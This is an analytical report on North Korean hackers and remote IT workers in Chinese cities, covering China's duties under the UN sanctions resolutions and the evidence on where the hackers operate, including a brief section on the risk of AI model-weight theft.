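# North Korean hackers and IT workers in China, and what they suggest about policing AI theft

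## Who are North Korea's hackers and remote IT workers?

North Korea (the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) is a one-party state under heavy United Nations sanctions for its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. The sanctions shut off much of its ordinary trade, and the government has made up part of the loss through hacking and remote IT work. The hackers break into foreign systems and steal money or secrets. The IT workers write software for foreign clients who do not know whom they are paying, and send most of the pay home. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, links the growth of this IT work to the sanctions, which had reduced older sources of foreign currency. *How North Korea turned its tech talent into a global money-making machine* (Kim and Reddy, 2026) follows former workers from a programme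 that has placed people in some of the world's biggest companies. Both hackers and IT workers have worked from Chinese cities such as Shenyang, Dandong and Dalian, though there is less evidence for the hackers there, and it is older.

An IT worker is a North Korean who does paid computer work for foreign clients, usually under a false identity, and hands most of the pay to the state. A hacking unit is a state team whose main task is breaking into computer systems to spy, steal or disrupt. IT workers who go abroad travel as a delegation, a team under a manager and a parent state body. The delegation usually trades under the name of a front company, a firm that hides the state body's involvement. It also relies on facilitators, people outside the team who lend identities, bank accounts, premises or equipment. Facilitators need not be North Korean or based in Asia. In October 2026 the US Department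 of Justice charged 14 people over schemes to place North Koreans in American firms and seized 187 devices (Reddy, 2026, *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms*).

The fullest public account of both groups is *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). The MSMT consists of eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, which began monitoring sanctions outside the UN after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's Panel of Experts in 2024. Much of the report rests on intelligence that the member states do not publish. The chain of command described below is therefore what these governments, which all oppose the programme, believe to be true. Private security firms support parts of it.

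### The chain of command

Most of the hackers answer to the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency. The MSMT places at least seven hacking groups in the RGB's Third Bureau, most of them in three establishments.

The 110 Research Institute, probably the largest, focuses on raising money. Its hackers attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and in 2017 released WannaCry, which locked more than 300,000 computers for ransom. Around that time the RGB formed a team to steal cryptocurrency. One group that grew out of it, which security firms call TraderTraitor, stole about $2.58 billion between January 2024 and September 2025. The MSMT uses the name "Lazarus Group" only for this institute, though newspapers apply it to almost any North Korean hacker.

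The 63 Research Center mostly spies. Its best-known group, Kimsuky, sends deceptive messages to officials, journalists and foreign policy researchers to gain access to their private documents. Office 970 includes Andariel, which tries to steal technical designs from defence, aerospace and nuclear firms. Andariel has also held American hospitals' computers to ransom to cover its running costs.

Some hackers work outside the RGB, including a group in the Ministry of State Security, the secret police, that spies on defectors and human rights organisations. The RGB is still growing. CyberScoop describes a new Research Center 227, which has 90 staff and works around the clock on AI-based hacking tools. One MSMT member state thinks the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, probably has a direct line to the RGB for significant operations, and even to the units that carry them out.

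The sums stolen have kept rising. In February 2025, TraderTraitor took nearly $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, then the largest such theft on record. *North Korea's $6.36B crypto heist* (Hill and Reddy, 2026) discusses a theft more than four times as large from the exchange Binance, in which North Korean hackers allegedly reached an engineer through a fake job offer.

IT workers have no single headquarters of this kind. *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat*, which the security firm Flare researched with IBM, found teams in government bodies, party organisations, front companies and public-private partnerships. Four parent bodies matter most for the teams in China and elsewhere, and all four are on the UN sanctions list.

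| Parent body | Its main business | Offices that run IT teams |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions Industry Department | Ballistic missiles; oversight of the nuclear programme | 313 General Bureau (the most IT companies), 75 Guidance Bureau |
| Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry | Daily running of the nuclear weapons programme | 607 Management Office |
| Ministry of National Defense | The armed forces; arms sales | Bureau 53, Bureau 61 |
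| Office 39 of the ruling Korean Workers' Party | Money for the leadership | Kyonghung Trading Bureau |

These bodies all exist for purposes other than writing software, and their IT teams earn cash for the offices above them. The parent bodies spend at least part of that cash on weapons, building projects at home and consumer goods. The connection to weapons is sometimes more direct. North Koreans at one company under the 75 Guidance Bureau, which also fields IT workers in China, had diagrams of missile guidance circuits and tried to buy drone parts in China or ship them through it.

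### Where the two groups overlap

The MSMT treats IT workers as one arm of a single cyber programme. *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report*, published by 38North, a website that specialises in North Korea, objects that this groups people who attack computer systems with people who earn wages, which obscures the business reasons for keeping the IT teams going. Flare likewise found that revenue is the workers' overriding motive, though some teams also steal data or extort their employers.

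The IT workers and hackers do overlap, though, and the clearest case involves a computer game. In early 2024 Sin Chong Min, who managed IT workers from inside North Korea, developed a cryptocurrency game and a website for it to steal players' passwords and coins. During the same period, Microsoft caught a hacking group, which it named Moonstone Sleet, using a fake company to promote a malicious game. It was the same game, DeTankWar, at the same web address. Sin had past ties to IT teams under the Ministry of National Defense, but the MSMT found nothing else connecting those teams with the hackers, and it does not know which state body Moonstone Sleet belongs to. The case therefore does not establish that the IT workers and hackers share a command.

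IT workers also steal cryptocurrency themselves, though far less than the hacking units do. The MSMT attributes nine of the thefts on its 2024 list to "DPRK IT workers". These total about $23 million of the list's $1.19 billion, or 2 percent. Some of the attributions are uncertain. The MSMT's list attributes a $55 million theft from the exchange BTCTurk to TraderTraitor, but a private firm quoted elsewhere in the same document blames IT workers. If the firm is right about that theft and one smaller case, the IT workers' share is still below 7 percent.

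The hackers also seem to be better than the IT workers at laundering money. In March 2024, probable IT workers, including a developer at the blockchain game Munchables, stole about $62.5 million from the game. They had taken about 17,400 ether, but then found that the services for moving it to other networks capped each transfer at 3 ether. They cashed out $6,220 and returned the rest the next day. By contrast, TraderTraitor and its helpers converted all of the Bybit money into ordinary currency within about seven months. 38 North also cites the Munchables case, and reasonably, because the thieves were competent programmers who did not know how to launder money.

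The distinction between hackers and IT workers holds for most purposes, but it describes jobs, and a person can change jobs or do two at once. At least one RGB office, the 722 Liaison Office, does both freelance IT work and hacking.

### What a worker must earn, and what he keeps

Young North Koreans with technical skills want these overseas IT postings. Few careers at home offer the same chance to earn money, as Kim and Reddy (2026) explain in *Far from home*, the second part of their series on former workers.

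Each posting comes with a quota. According to the MSMT, a worker must bring in at least $10,000 a month, and the manager is responsible for meeting that target. The best earn up to $100,000. The quota has probably risen over the years. Koh, a former IT worker, said in an interview carried by To Vima that the government raised it to $8,000 during the Covid-19 pandemic, when remote jobs became plentiful. Some workers must be falling short of $10,000. One manager in Russia set some of his men goals as low as $3,500 a month, and 38 North gives $3,500 to $10,000 as the typical range, whereas the MSMT gives $10,000 as the average for workers abroad.

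A worker normally owes half of his income to the organisation that sent him. The government takes at least another 5 to 10 percent, and partners, superiors and others also take a share. He may keep as little as 5 to 10 percent of the gross, which on $10,000 a month is $500 to $1,000, and in some cases he has to pay others from his own money. *US again labels North Korea among world's worst human traffickers* (Talman, 2026) reports a similar estimate from the US State Department, which puts the confiscated share of wages at up to 90 percent for North Korean labourers abroad in general. The documents behind Radio Free Asia's *Internal ledgers show how Pyongyang steals wages from its workers in China* (2026) are the first to confirm to outsiders how the state classifies such deductions, though they do not deal with IT workers in particular.

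Na Jeong-seok spent three years in a North Korean IT bureau before the state selected him to work in China. He gave his account to the human rights group Pscore, and in Asia News Network's *North Korean IT workers forced into brutal workloads, surveilled 24/7*, he recalls working without sleep because an assignment was going badly. Only workers who fill the quota receive a salary, and supervisors watch them day and night. Fortune reported that the workers are all men, and that those who earn too little can face beatings, prison and threats to relatives. These accounts come from people who left, and their experience may have been worse than most. But the former workers and the governments largely agree on how the money is divided.

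The state profits from this work. The MSMT estimates that IT workers earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024. Earning even the lower figure would take about 2,900 workers averaging $10,000 a month each. That is close to the top of the MSMT's count of workers at home and abroad, so either the earnings estimate is too high, or the worker count or the monthly average is too low.

### Why they work abroad, and why in China

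North Korea sends IT workers abroad despite its fear of defections, even though the MSMT estimates that a worker in Pyongyang may be able to earn about as much as one overseas. One reason is that the internet connection is more reliable abroad. Another is that workers abroad can deal more easily with the people and banks they rely on. An IT worker needs someone else's name to get hired and someone else's account to get paid. In the BBC's *North Korea sent me abroad to be a secret IT worker*, a former worker called "Jin-su" says people in Britain would hand over their identities after a little chat. He used borrowed names mainly to apply for American jobs, because they paid more. Facilitators in the West and in China then pass the earnings along. A team abroad can open accounts, meet its middlemen and find new ones. A team in North Korea can use such helpers too, but it depends on them more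 heavily, and an arrest or a closed account does it more damage.

This advantage may be shrinking. North Korea is adding room for IT workers at home in Pyongyang, Rason and Sinuiju, and Chinese and Russian telecommunications companies have helped expand its internet connection. Workers who stay in the country also aren't covered by the UN rule that required other countries to send North Korean earners home by December 2019.

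For now China is where most of the IT workers abroad are, as it is the largest destination for North Korean workers of every kind, according to the Lowy Institute's *North Korea’s overseas workers fund the regime*. Geography explains some of that. Dandong lies just across the Yalu River from Sinuiju, and Shenyang is a few hours inland. When the state sent Jong, a software developer, to China to earn money, he simply walked over the border and caught a bus to the city it had assigned him, in an older account that Pocket republished. (Its title speaks of a "hacker army", a reminder of how loosely writers have used the word.)

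Language and family background probably help as well. Many of China's ethnic Koreans live in the northeastern provinces along the border, and some own businesses there that can take in a North Korean team without attracting much notice. The MSMT reports that in the Dandong area, 15 people from an Office 39 company lived in the dormitory of a clothing factory owned by Jin Meishan, a Chinese citizen of Korean ethnicity. A local owner like Jin can give a team beds, an address and a plausible reason to be in the building, though one case is not enough to tell how common the arrangement is.

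China also offers a way to get paid. IT workers there often receive money through accounts in the names of Chinese citizens, and the MSMT found that North Koreans had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder IT earnings or stolen cryptocurrency. The hacking units, even when working from Pyongyang, rely heavily on private traders in China who take cryptocurrency and pay out yuan.

### Model weights

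North Korea's hackers and IT workers are known for targeting wages and cryptocurrency, but AI companies' model weights are also worth stealing. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Producing them takes enormous amounts of computing, but anyone who copies the files can run the model without its developer. The fear is greatest for frontier models, the most capable of their time. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, look out for misuse and close a customer's account. A thief with the weights avoids these controls. He can retrain the copy until it stops refusing, use it to look for weaknesses in other people's software, or sell it, and nobody can recall it. He would still need many advanced chips to run a large model, and North Korea may have trouble getting them. But it has units that get into well-guarded companies through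 a single employee, and IT workers who apply for jobs in AI and other industries. If such a theft ran through Shenyang or Dandong, the Chinese authorities would be better placed than anyone to interrupt it. How they have treated the North Koreans already working there is the best available evidence of whether they would.

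## What must China do under UN resolutions?

China's duties come from the UN Security Council's sanctions resolutions on North Korea, which bind every UN member. Resolutions 2270 (March 2016), 2375 (September 2017) and 2397 (December 2017) matter most for hackers and IT workers. China, which has a permanent seat and a veto on the Council, voted for all three and helped draft Resolution 2270. Ukraine's delegate commended the American and Chinese drafters of that resolution, according to the meeting record in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2016).

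### Work permits, joint ventures and repatriation

Paragraph 17 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2375* (2017) forbids states to give North Koreans work permits unless the Council's sanctions committee approves the job in advance, for instance because humanitarian aid depends on it. The ban exempted people whose written contracts predated the resolution. A member state told the UN Panel of Experts that a decoration company in Shenyang had hired five North Koreans in May 2019 to develop artificial intelligence products, under a contract signed that April. The exemption would not cover that contract, which was signed about nineteen months after the resolution.

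Paragraph 18 required states to close all joint ventures and "cooperative entities" with North Korean partners within 120 days, by 9 January 2018. The committee could approve exceptions, chiefly for nonprofit public utilities, and the Council exempted existing hydroelectric projects between China and North Korea. The paragraph does not define a cooperative entity. The term clearly covers a firm that Chinese and North Korean partners run together, but a Chinese company that only lends a North Korean team its address could argue that it isn't one.

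Neither paragraph required workers already in China to leave. Paragraph 8 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397* (2017) added that duty three months later. It required states to send home all North Koreans "earning income in that Member State's jurisdiction", along with their government minders, and made no exception for older contracts. States had to do this immediately, and within 24 months at the latest, so the deadline was 22 December 2019.

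The requirement to send workers home has exceptions. A state need not return someone who is also its own citizen, or anyone whose return would violate the law, particularly refugee or human rights law. The requirement is also subject to the agreements that protect UN premises and staff. An IT worker who asked for asylum might qualify for an exception, but wanting to stay for another contract would not be enough. There is no exception for students or trainees.

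### Students, trainees and foreign clients

Host governments can still argue that a person with a student or training visa is not a worker. The MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) accuses the Russian government of setting up a student visa scheme to disguise North Korean labourers. Eight months before the deadline, Daily NK's *North Korean workers use visa fraud to stay in China* reported that workers were going home to extend expired visas and returning to China through Dandong.

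The argument works for a real student who earns nothing. But paragraph 8 applies to North Koreans who earn income and does not mention visas, so it covers a trainee who draws a wage. The UN Panel of Experts took this view in 2020 and investigated North Koreans regardless of their visa or type of income. Calling programmers trainees could also breach Resolution 2270, which bans teaching North Koreans subjects that could help their nuclear or missile programmes, including "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences". A course in web design probably falls outside that ban.

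Paragraph 8 is harder to apply to workers whose clients are all foreign. Suppose a North Korean programmer in Shenyang works for an American company, which pays him through an online platform into an account outside China. He has no Chinese employer or customers. Beijing could argue that he earns his income in the United States, so paragraph 8 does not apply to him.

This reading is weak. Paragraph 8 opens with the Council's concern that North Koreans work in other states to generate "foreign export earnings", and a programmer with foreign clients does that. It would also defeat the rule, because the United States cannot repatriate a man who is in Shenyang, and if China had no duty to do so, nobody would. The Panel counted freelance programmers with clients in Canada, Serbia, Ukraine and elsewhere among North Korea's overseas workers, and the MSMT does the same, but neither body's interpretation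 binds China.

### Expulsion and the asset freeze

The duty to expel is older and has no deadline. Paragraph 14 of Resolution 2270 requires a state to expel any foreigner it determines is working for a person or body on the UN sanctions list, or is helping to evade the sanctions. There are exceptions for court proceedings, medical or other humanitarian needs, and cases the sanctions committee approves. The rule applies to foreigners of every nationality, including a Russian or Vietnamese facilitator in Dandong as well as a North Korean, but not to Chinese citizens.

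The word "determines" leaves China to decide whether someone is working for a listed body, and the paragraph sets no standard of proof or timetable. If the authorities never investigate, they are never obliged to act. Paragraph 8 of Resolution 2397 is stricter in this respect because it applies to everyone who earns income, whoever employs them.

Resolution 1718 of 2006 requires states to freeze the funds and other economic resources of listed bodies and of anyone acting for them. Resolution 2270 widened the freeze to other parts of the North Korean government and ruling party that a state determines are connected with the weapons programmes or other banned activities. The freeze covers property that these bodies control indirectly, such as an account in someone else's name. States must also stop people on their territory from making funds or resources available to them.

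### A team in Dandong

Several of these duties apply to the 15-person team that lived in a clothing factory's dormitory near Dandong. Its company, Kyonghung Information Technology Exchange, belongs to a trading bureau of Office 39. The team built gambling websites, typically charging $5,000 plus a monthly fee, and took some payments through bank accounts borrowed from Chinese citizens. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team also links the company's director, Kim Kwang Myong, to the RGB.

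| Fact | China's duty |
|---|---|
| North Koreans earn income in Dandong | Send them home, with any government minder (Resolution 2397, paragraph 8) |
| They work for Office 39, which is on the UN list | Expel them (Resolution 2270, paragraph 14) |
| The director has ties to the RGB, also on the list | Expel him on this ground too, if he works for it |
| A Chinese-owned factory houses the team | End any business arrangement with a listed body (Resolution 2270, paragraph 15) and close any cooperative entity (Resolution 2375, paragraph 18) |
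| Clients pay into borrowed Chinese accounts | Freeze the money that the team controls (Resolutions 1718 and 2270) |
| The team sends much of its revenue to Pyongyang every month | Block the transfers (Resolutions 2094 and 2270) |

The duty to repatriate is the easiest to establish, because it requires only that the people are North Korean and earn money in China. To expel them, the authorities would also have to accept their connection with Office 39. The factory's position is the least certain. Renting out beds may not make its owner, Jin Meishan, a partner in a cooperative entity, but the ban on business arrangements with listed bodies is broader and could well cover a lease. Because Jin is a Chinese citizen, China could not expel her, but it would have to stop her from supplying resources to Office 39.

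A Chinese office broke Resolution 2375's ban on work permits if it gave the team permits after September 2017 without the committee's approval, but whether any did is unknown. If the men entered on other visas, the ban may not apply, but they still had to go home. China's duties would be the same if the team had built harmless shopping sites instead of gambling sites.

All of this assumes that the MSMT's largely unpublished intelligence on the team is correct.

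### What China told the UN

China responded quickly to UN resolutions, at least formally. *Overview of the DPRK Sanctions Regime* (Niu, 2024) says the foreign ministry sends each new resolution to the other ministries and the provinces, usually within two working days. It took one working day for Resolution 2375. Other agencies then published notices on North Koreans' work permits and on closing enterprises linked to North Korea. Niu found no public document that put the financial sanctions into effect, and in its reports to the UN, China credits only unnamed "competent Chinese authorities". The public record is therefore weakest on financial sanctions, the duty most relevant to borrowed bank accounts.

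Resolution 2397 also required two reports on repatriation, a midterm one by March 2019 and a final one by March 2020. China did not publish its one-page midterm report, but Reuters saw a copy, and the South China Morning Post carried the story in *China sent home more than half of its North Korean workers* (2019). China said it had repatriated more than half of its North Korean workers during 2018 but did not give the number. The fraction mattered because the resolution required an explanation from any state that had sent home less than half.

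China gave no starting figure, so nobody outside its government could check its claim to have sent home more than half of its North Korean workers. The *Post*'s version of the story gives an American estimate of about 50,000 North Korean workers in China, while Gulf Today's *Russia, China tell UN they sent home over half N.Korean workers* (2019) gives 80,000. "More than half" could therefore mean more than 25,000 people or more than 40,000. The lower estimate fits better with the story's other numbers, which put 30,000 workers in Russia and nearly 100,000 worldwide. By contrast, Russia said it had sent home nearly two-thirds of about 30,000 workers, and Vietnam reported 51 out of 94, according to NK News. China did at least file a report, which only about 50 states had done by December 2019.

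China also answered questions about particular cases, though not always helpfully. The UN Panel of Experts asked about the Korea Computer Center, which sent IT workers to Dandong and Yanbian, and about Jong Song Hwa, its representative in Yanbian. China replied that the Panel had offered no concrete evidence and that the information was too fragmentary for a targeted investigation, but that Chinese authorities were still looking into the case. China objected to the evidence and did not claim that the workers were students or that their income came from abroad. The Panel's report did contain some evidence, including Jong's passport number and the names of two companies.

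### From the Panel of Experts to the MSMT

The Security Council created the Panel in 2009 to monitor the sanctions, and the Panel published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024. Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024, and China abstained, but the sanctions remain in force. The MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) attributes the veto to Russia's wish to escape scrutiny, since the Panel had begun to investigate Russia's arms trade with North Korea.

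China had a national on the Panel, which gave it influence over what the Panel published. Niu reports that this member sought instructions from China's UN mission and that China often pressed for the removal of embarrassing passages. In 2020 a Panel report was posted online and taken down the same day because of Chinese reservations. But China also cooperated, answering 15 of 19 requests for information in the Panel's reports for 2014 to 2016. The United States had answered 2 of 7, and UN members as a whole about a third. Because China had this influence and took part in the Panel's work, it cannot easily dismiss the published findings about it as the work of its rivals.

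The MSMT took up the Panel's work in October 2024. It is not a UN body, though some press reports call it one. It draws on its members' intelligence and public sources. For its cyber report, it also drew on companies such as Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, and Mandiant, which investigates hacking. It says it checked this material against multiple sources and has high confidence in the result. For its labour report of September 2026, the MSMT also notified 35 countries in advance and included replies that contained substantive new information. It acknowledged that it could not independently verify everything it took from the media.

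North Korea rejects the MSMT. Its state news agency called the team a "ghost group" backed by the United States and described its inquiries as unlawful interference (Hou 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*). Russia had used its veto to end this kind of monitoring, and the MSMT's first report was about Russia's own violations. China has long opposed sanctions that Western states impose without the Security Council, and a monitoring team formed outside the Council is open to the same objection.

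The objection has some force. The Council gave the MSMT no mandate, and even the participating states asked the Council to bring back the Panel in their *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025). But China's duties do not depend on who reports a violation, so they still apply if the MSMT gives Beijing the correct address of a team of North Koreans earning income in Dandong.

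### Stolen software and AI models

None of these duties is specifically about hacking or the theft of software or AI models. The MSMT's list of UN provisions that apply to North Korea's cyber activity and IT work covers money, permits, joint ventures, scientific cooperation and repatriation. Whether China must remove a North Korean thief therefore depends on whom he works for and whether he earns income in China, not on what he steals.

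This matters more for hacking units than for IT workers. An RGB hacker who worked from an office in Shenyang to copy a model's weights might have no income in China, if all his pay came from the North Korean state. Beijing could then dispute that paragraph 8 applied to him, but it would still have to expel him once it accepted that he worked for the RGB. If he did the same thing from Pyongyang through a rented Chinese server, there would be nobody in China to expel.

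Other provisions might cover the weights themselves. Resolution 2270 counts intangible assets as economic resources if they could be used to obtain money, so weights that the RGB kept on a Chinese server could fall under the asset freeze. The resolution also bans the transfer to North Korea of any item that a state determines could contribute to the nuclear or missile programmes, or to sanctions evasion. The UN Panel of Experts read older rules similarly broadly when it investigated cyberattacks on India's space agency and a nuclear power plant as possible breaches of the arms embargo. But the transfer ban again depends on China itself determining that the weights could contribute to these activities, and a freeze is poorly suited to a file that someone can copy to Pyongyang before it takes effect.

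Resolution 2397 bans supplying North Korea with industrial machinery under customs codes 84 and 85, which include computers and chips. China would therefore have a much clearer duty to stop a shipment of AI servers at the Dandong border than to stop the theft of a model to run on them.

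## Have hackers operated from Chinese cities?

North Korean hackers have probably worked from Chinese cities, but most of the evidence is old. One defector described a hacking network in Shenyang that dated back to the late 1990s. The evidence is better for Park Jin Hyok, whom the United States charged over the attack on Sony Pictures. He lived in Dalian from about 2010 until late 2013 or early 2014. No investigator has publicly shown where the people behind the latest cryptocurrency thefts were.

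Evidence that hackers have operated from Chinese cities has to show where the hackers themselves were. A hacker in Pyongyang can rent a Chinese server or sell stolen cryptocurrency to a trader in Shenzhen without leaving North Korea. Press reports often treat any Chinese connection as a sign that the hackers are in China.

### Bureau 121 and the Chilbosan Hotel

Kim Heung-kwang taught computer science in Pyongyang before he escaped in 2004. In January 2015, about six weeks after the attack on Sony, he told CNN (2015) that a secret network of hackers called Bureau 121 was working in Shenyang. Its members held regular jobs by day, in a city where the North Korean government owned a hotel, a restaurant and other businesses. Kim thought Shenyang suited them because they could work there unnoticed and the internet connection was good.

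Kim had some inside knowledge because some of his students had joined the network. But he said its large-scale operations began in 2005, a year after his escape, so he must have learned about them secondhand. The North Korean embassy in Beijing declined to comment.

The claim that hackers used the Chilbosan, a North Korean hotel in Shenyang, has a weaker basis. Steve Sin, a US Army major who worked as a senior analyst in South Korea, wrote in 2009 that some members of the unit operated from the hotel. But according to SoraNews24's *Inside the luxury Chinese hotel where North Korea keeps its army* (2014), Sin was passing on what a defector had said in 2004. Kim escaped that same year, so the two accounts may share a source.

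Outsiders knew very little about the unit at the time. SoraNews24 cites one report that it had 17,000 members, and a defector who described ten teams of fewer than five people each, which would be fewer than 50 people in total.

Reporters could confirm that North Korea had businesses in Shenyang because these were open to the public. The presence of hackers is harder to confirm. No well-known intrusion has been publicly traced to the Chilbosan hotel, and a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), published after the hotel had closed, still said only that it "allegedly" housed hackers.

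The witnesses may also have mistaken ordinary programmers for hackers. A North Korean programmer in a Shenyang hotel could have been building websites for paying clients, and a defector who heard about him secondhand could easily have called him a hacker. The witnesses' story is plausible, but it shows at most that hackers may have worked in Shenyang in the early 2000s.

### Park Jin Hyok in Dalian

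The evidence about Park is much better, because it comes largely from his own email. In a sworn statement, *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), FBI agent Nathan Shields accused Park of belonging to the group that attacked Sony, robbed Bangladesh's central bank and wrote WannaCry. Shields drew on about 100 search warrants for some 1,000 email and social media accounts, and about 85 formal requests to foreign countries. A complaint only has to show probable cause, and no court has tested this one at trial.

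Park worked for Chosun Expo, which North and South Korea set up as a joint venture to run a shopping and lottery website. After the South Koreans withdrew, the North kept the company and used it to sell software, freelance programming and gambling products. Shields concluded that it was a front company that earned money for Lab 110, a state hacking organisation that is probably the RGB's 110 Research Institute. Chosun Expo had offices in China and North Korea, according to the Justice Department's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged* (2018).

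In Dalian, Park lived as an IT worker in a delegation much like today's. His team wrote ordinary software for clients around the world, some of whom knew they were hiring North Koreans. A manager oversaw Chosun Expo's staff in China, and a political minder watched them. A witness who had dealt with the company told investigators that some of the staff kept only a very small fraction of their pay.

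The emails date his stay fairly closely:

| Date | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 23 September 2010 | Someone opens an email account in the name "Jin Hyok Park" from an internet address in Dalian |
| 10 January 2011 | Park's department head tells a client that "Pak Jin Hek" will replace another developer, and attaches his résumé and photograph |
| 29 April 2011 | The account's user emails himself a map link to a spot in Dalian, under the subject "My Current Location" |
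| May 2011 | "Mr Jin Hyok" writes that by September he will have lived in Dalian for a year, after three years of going back and forth for work |
| 2012–2013 | He sends emails about programming jobs, mostly from Dalian internet addresses |
| 4 September 2013 | Another North Korean programmer lists him among "dismissed personnel" |
| 13 September 2013 | An email indicates that he will stay on the client's projects a while longer |
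| 21 February 2014 | An email refers to him as already dismissed |
| November 2014 | Hackers attack Sony Pictures |

Park was probably not in China during the Sony attack, because his posting there had ended at least eight months earlier, between September 2013 and February 2014. Shields is not entirely consistent about when Park went home, but both versions put his return before the attack. In one passage Park appears to have returned by 2014, and in another he returned "shortly before" the attack. People then used his accounts from North Korea. The crimes in the complaint begin in September 2014, after the period when Park is known to have been in Dalian.

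He may still have done some hacking there. On 6 March 2011 the user of his account sent an email about a messaging program from a Dalian address, and a minute later emailed himself a file called "proxymini.zip". The name suggests a small proxy program, which relays internet traffic and can hide a user's location. Hackers use such programs, but so do IT workers who want to hide their nationality from clients.

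The accounts Park used for his paid work also had many links to accounts in the name "Kim Hyon Woo", an alias that the hackers used against Sony and the Bangladeshi bank. The two sets of accounts shared access to an encrypted file, and some of Park's work accounts had the alias in their address books. Shields argued that hackers do not let strangers near their equipment, so Park must have belonged to the group. This is a good argument, but it does not show that he attacked anyone while he was in Dalian.

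Other subjects of the investigation also had a connection to Dalian. They were Park's associates at Chosun Expo and worked for the same client, which employed programmers in the city. Shields stated outright that members of the conspiracy had operated from North Korea and "in China among other places". However, he supported the general point about front companies in China partly with published reporting, some of which may come from the same few defectors.

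The FBI's wanted notice for Park, which ccinfo.nl reproduced, is similarly vague. It mentions that he travelled to China and did legitimate IT work "in addition to" activities for the RGB, but doesn't specify where those activities took place. The Washington Times (2018) noted that nothing in the complaint appeared to show that the Chinese authorities were involved in the hacking.

The complaint is therefore strong evidence that an alleged RGB hacker lived in Dalian for about three years, but much weaker evidence that he hacked from there.

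### What an internet address can show

An IP address is the number that identifies a connection on the internet. Organisations register these numbers in blocks, and anyone can look up who holds a block and in which country. The lookup does not show who is using a particular address or where they are.

Shields counted two blocks of IP addresses as North Korean. A company in Pyongyang holds the 1,024 addresses from 175.45.176.0 to 175.45.179.255. A company in China holds the 256 addresses from 210.52.109.0 to 210.52.109.255, but North Korea has leased or used them since before it received its own block in about 2009. An investigator who looks up one of these 256 addresses will therefore find a Chinese company, even if the user is in Pyongyang.

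Both blocks appear in the October 2025 report of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. It links devices used by the RGB's 722 Liaison Office to nine addresses in the Pyongyang block, 175.45.178.11 to 175.45.178.19. Their activity also overlapped with activity across the whole Chinese-registered block. This overlap doesn't show whether the office has people in China, because North Korea has used those addresses for so long that the devices could just as well have been in Pyongyang.

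The Sony case has the same problem. The hackers used the same address in the attack and in other operations, and Shields calls it "North Korean IP Address #2". His definition of "North Korean" includes the block registered in China, so the label alone does not prove that the hackers were in North Korea. It still makes North Korea the most likely location, because people there are the obvious users of the country's addresses.

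Hackers can also hide behind other people's addresses. They may pay for a proxy service or send their traffic through a stranger's computer that they have broken into, so the victim sees only the address of the proxy or the hijacked computer. The user of Park's Facebook account, for example, logged in through a Canadian address on three days in January and June 2011, when other evidence indicates Park was living in Dalian. Likewise, a Chinese address in the records of an attack may not mean the hacker was in China.

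An address alone is only a lead, but Park's Dalian addresses are convincing because they agree with the map link and with his own remarks about living in the city.

### The 2021 indictment and Song Kum Hyok

In February 2021 American prosecutors announced a wider indictment that added two more alleged RGB hackers, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il, to the case against Park. They alleged that North Korea had at times stationed the defendants in other countries, including China and Russia. This is one of the most direct official statements that RGB hackers have worked abroad. The indictment also covers crimes up to 2020, years after Park left Dalian. But it does not tie a particular theft to a Chinese city, and "at times" could include a period of ordinary IT work like Park's.

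The MSMT reports that in 2017 a Chinese trader, Zhang Yujun, laundered stolen bitcoin and paid the proceeds into an account Jon held at the Agricultural Bank of China in Dandong under the name Wang Yanhong. Jon may have visited Dandong to use the account, but North Korean hackers keep several Chinese accounts under Chinese identities, and a helper could have opened this one or withdrawn the cash.

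The case of Song Kum Hyok suggests that some hackers can work with people in China from North Korea. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Song in July 2025 and described him as a member of Andariel, the RGB group that steals military technology. *Treasury sanctions key player behind North Korean IT worker scheme* (Greig, 2025) reports that Song was based in North Korea. In 2022 and 2023, he allegedly used Americans' names, addresses and Social Security numbers to create false identities for IT workers in China and Russia.

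If the Treasury is right about Song, his case is good evidence that the two groups cooperate. It is not evidence that Andariel has people in China, because the hacker was in North Korea and the people in China were IT workers. Headlines about sanctions on a "hacker" and IT workers in China can easily suggest otherwise.

### The files of a suspected Kimsuky operator

In August 2025 two hackers who called themselves Saber and cyb0rg released files copied from the computer of a suspected member of Kimsuky, the RGB's best-known spying group, and described them in the hacker magazine *Phrack*. The files included records of attacks on South Korea's military counterintelligence command and source code from its foreign ministry's email system. The pair thought the operator was North Korean because of his targets and his links to earlier Kimsuky attacks. He also kept regular hours, from about nine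 to five Pyongyang time.

Other researchers thought he was Chinese. He had translated Korean text into Chinese, visited Chinese websites and used tools associated with Chinese hacking groups. Researchers at Korea University in Seoul also found that he stopped work on Chinese public holidays. South Korea's National Intelligence Service said in October 2025 that it did not yet have enough technical evidence to identify him.

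The office hours are weak evidence, because Beijing is only an hour behind Pyongyang. The holidays and websites would fit a North Korean posted to China as well as a Chinese hacker. The translations are harder to explain if he was North Korean, since he would hardly need Chinese to understand a Korean document. He might, though, have been preparing the translations for a Chinese colleague.

The operator would be the best recent example of a North Korean hacker in China if that is what he was. But he may have been Chinese, in which case his files reveal little about where North Koreans work. Until someone establishes his nationality and location, the leak is weak evidence either way.

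### Binance and other recent thefts

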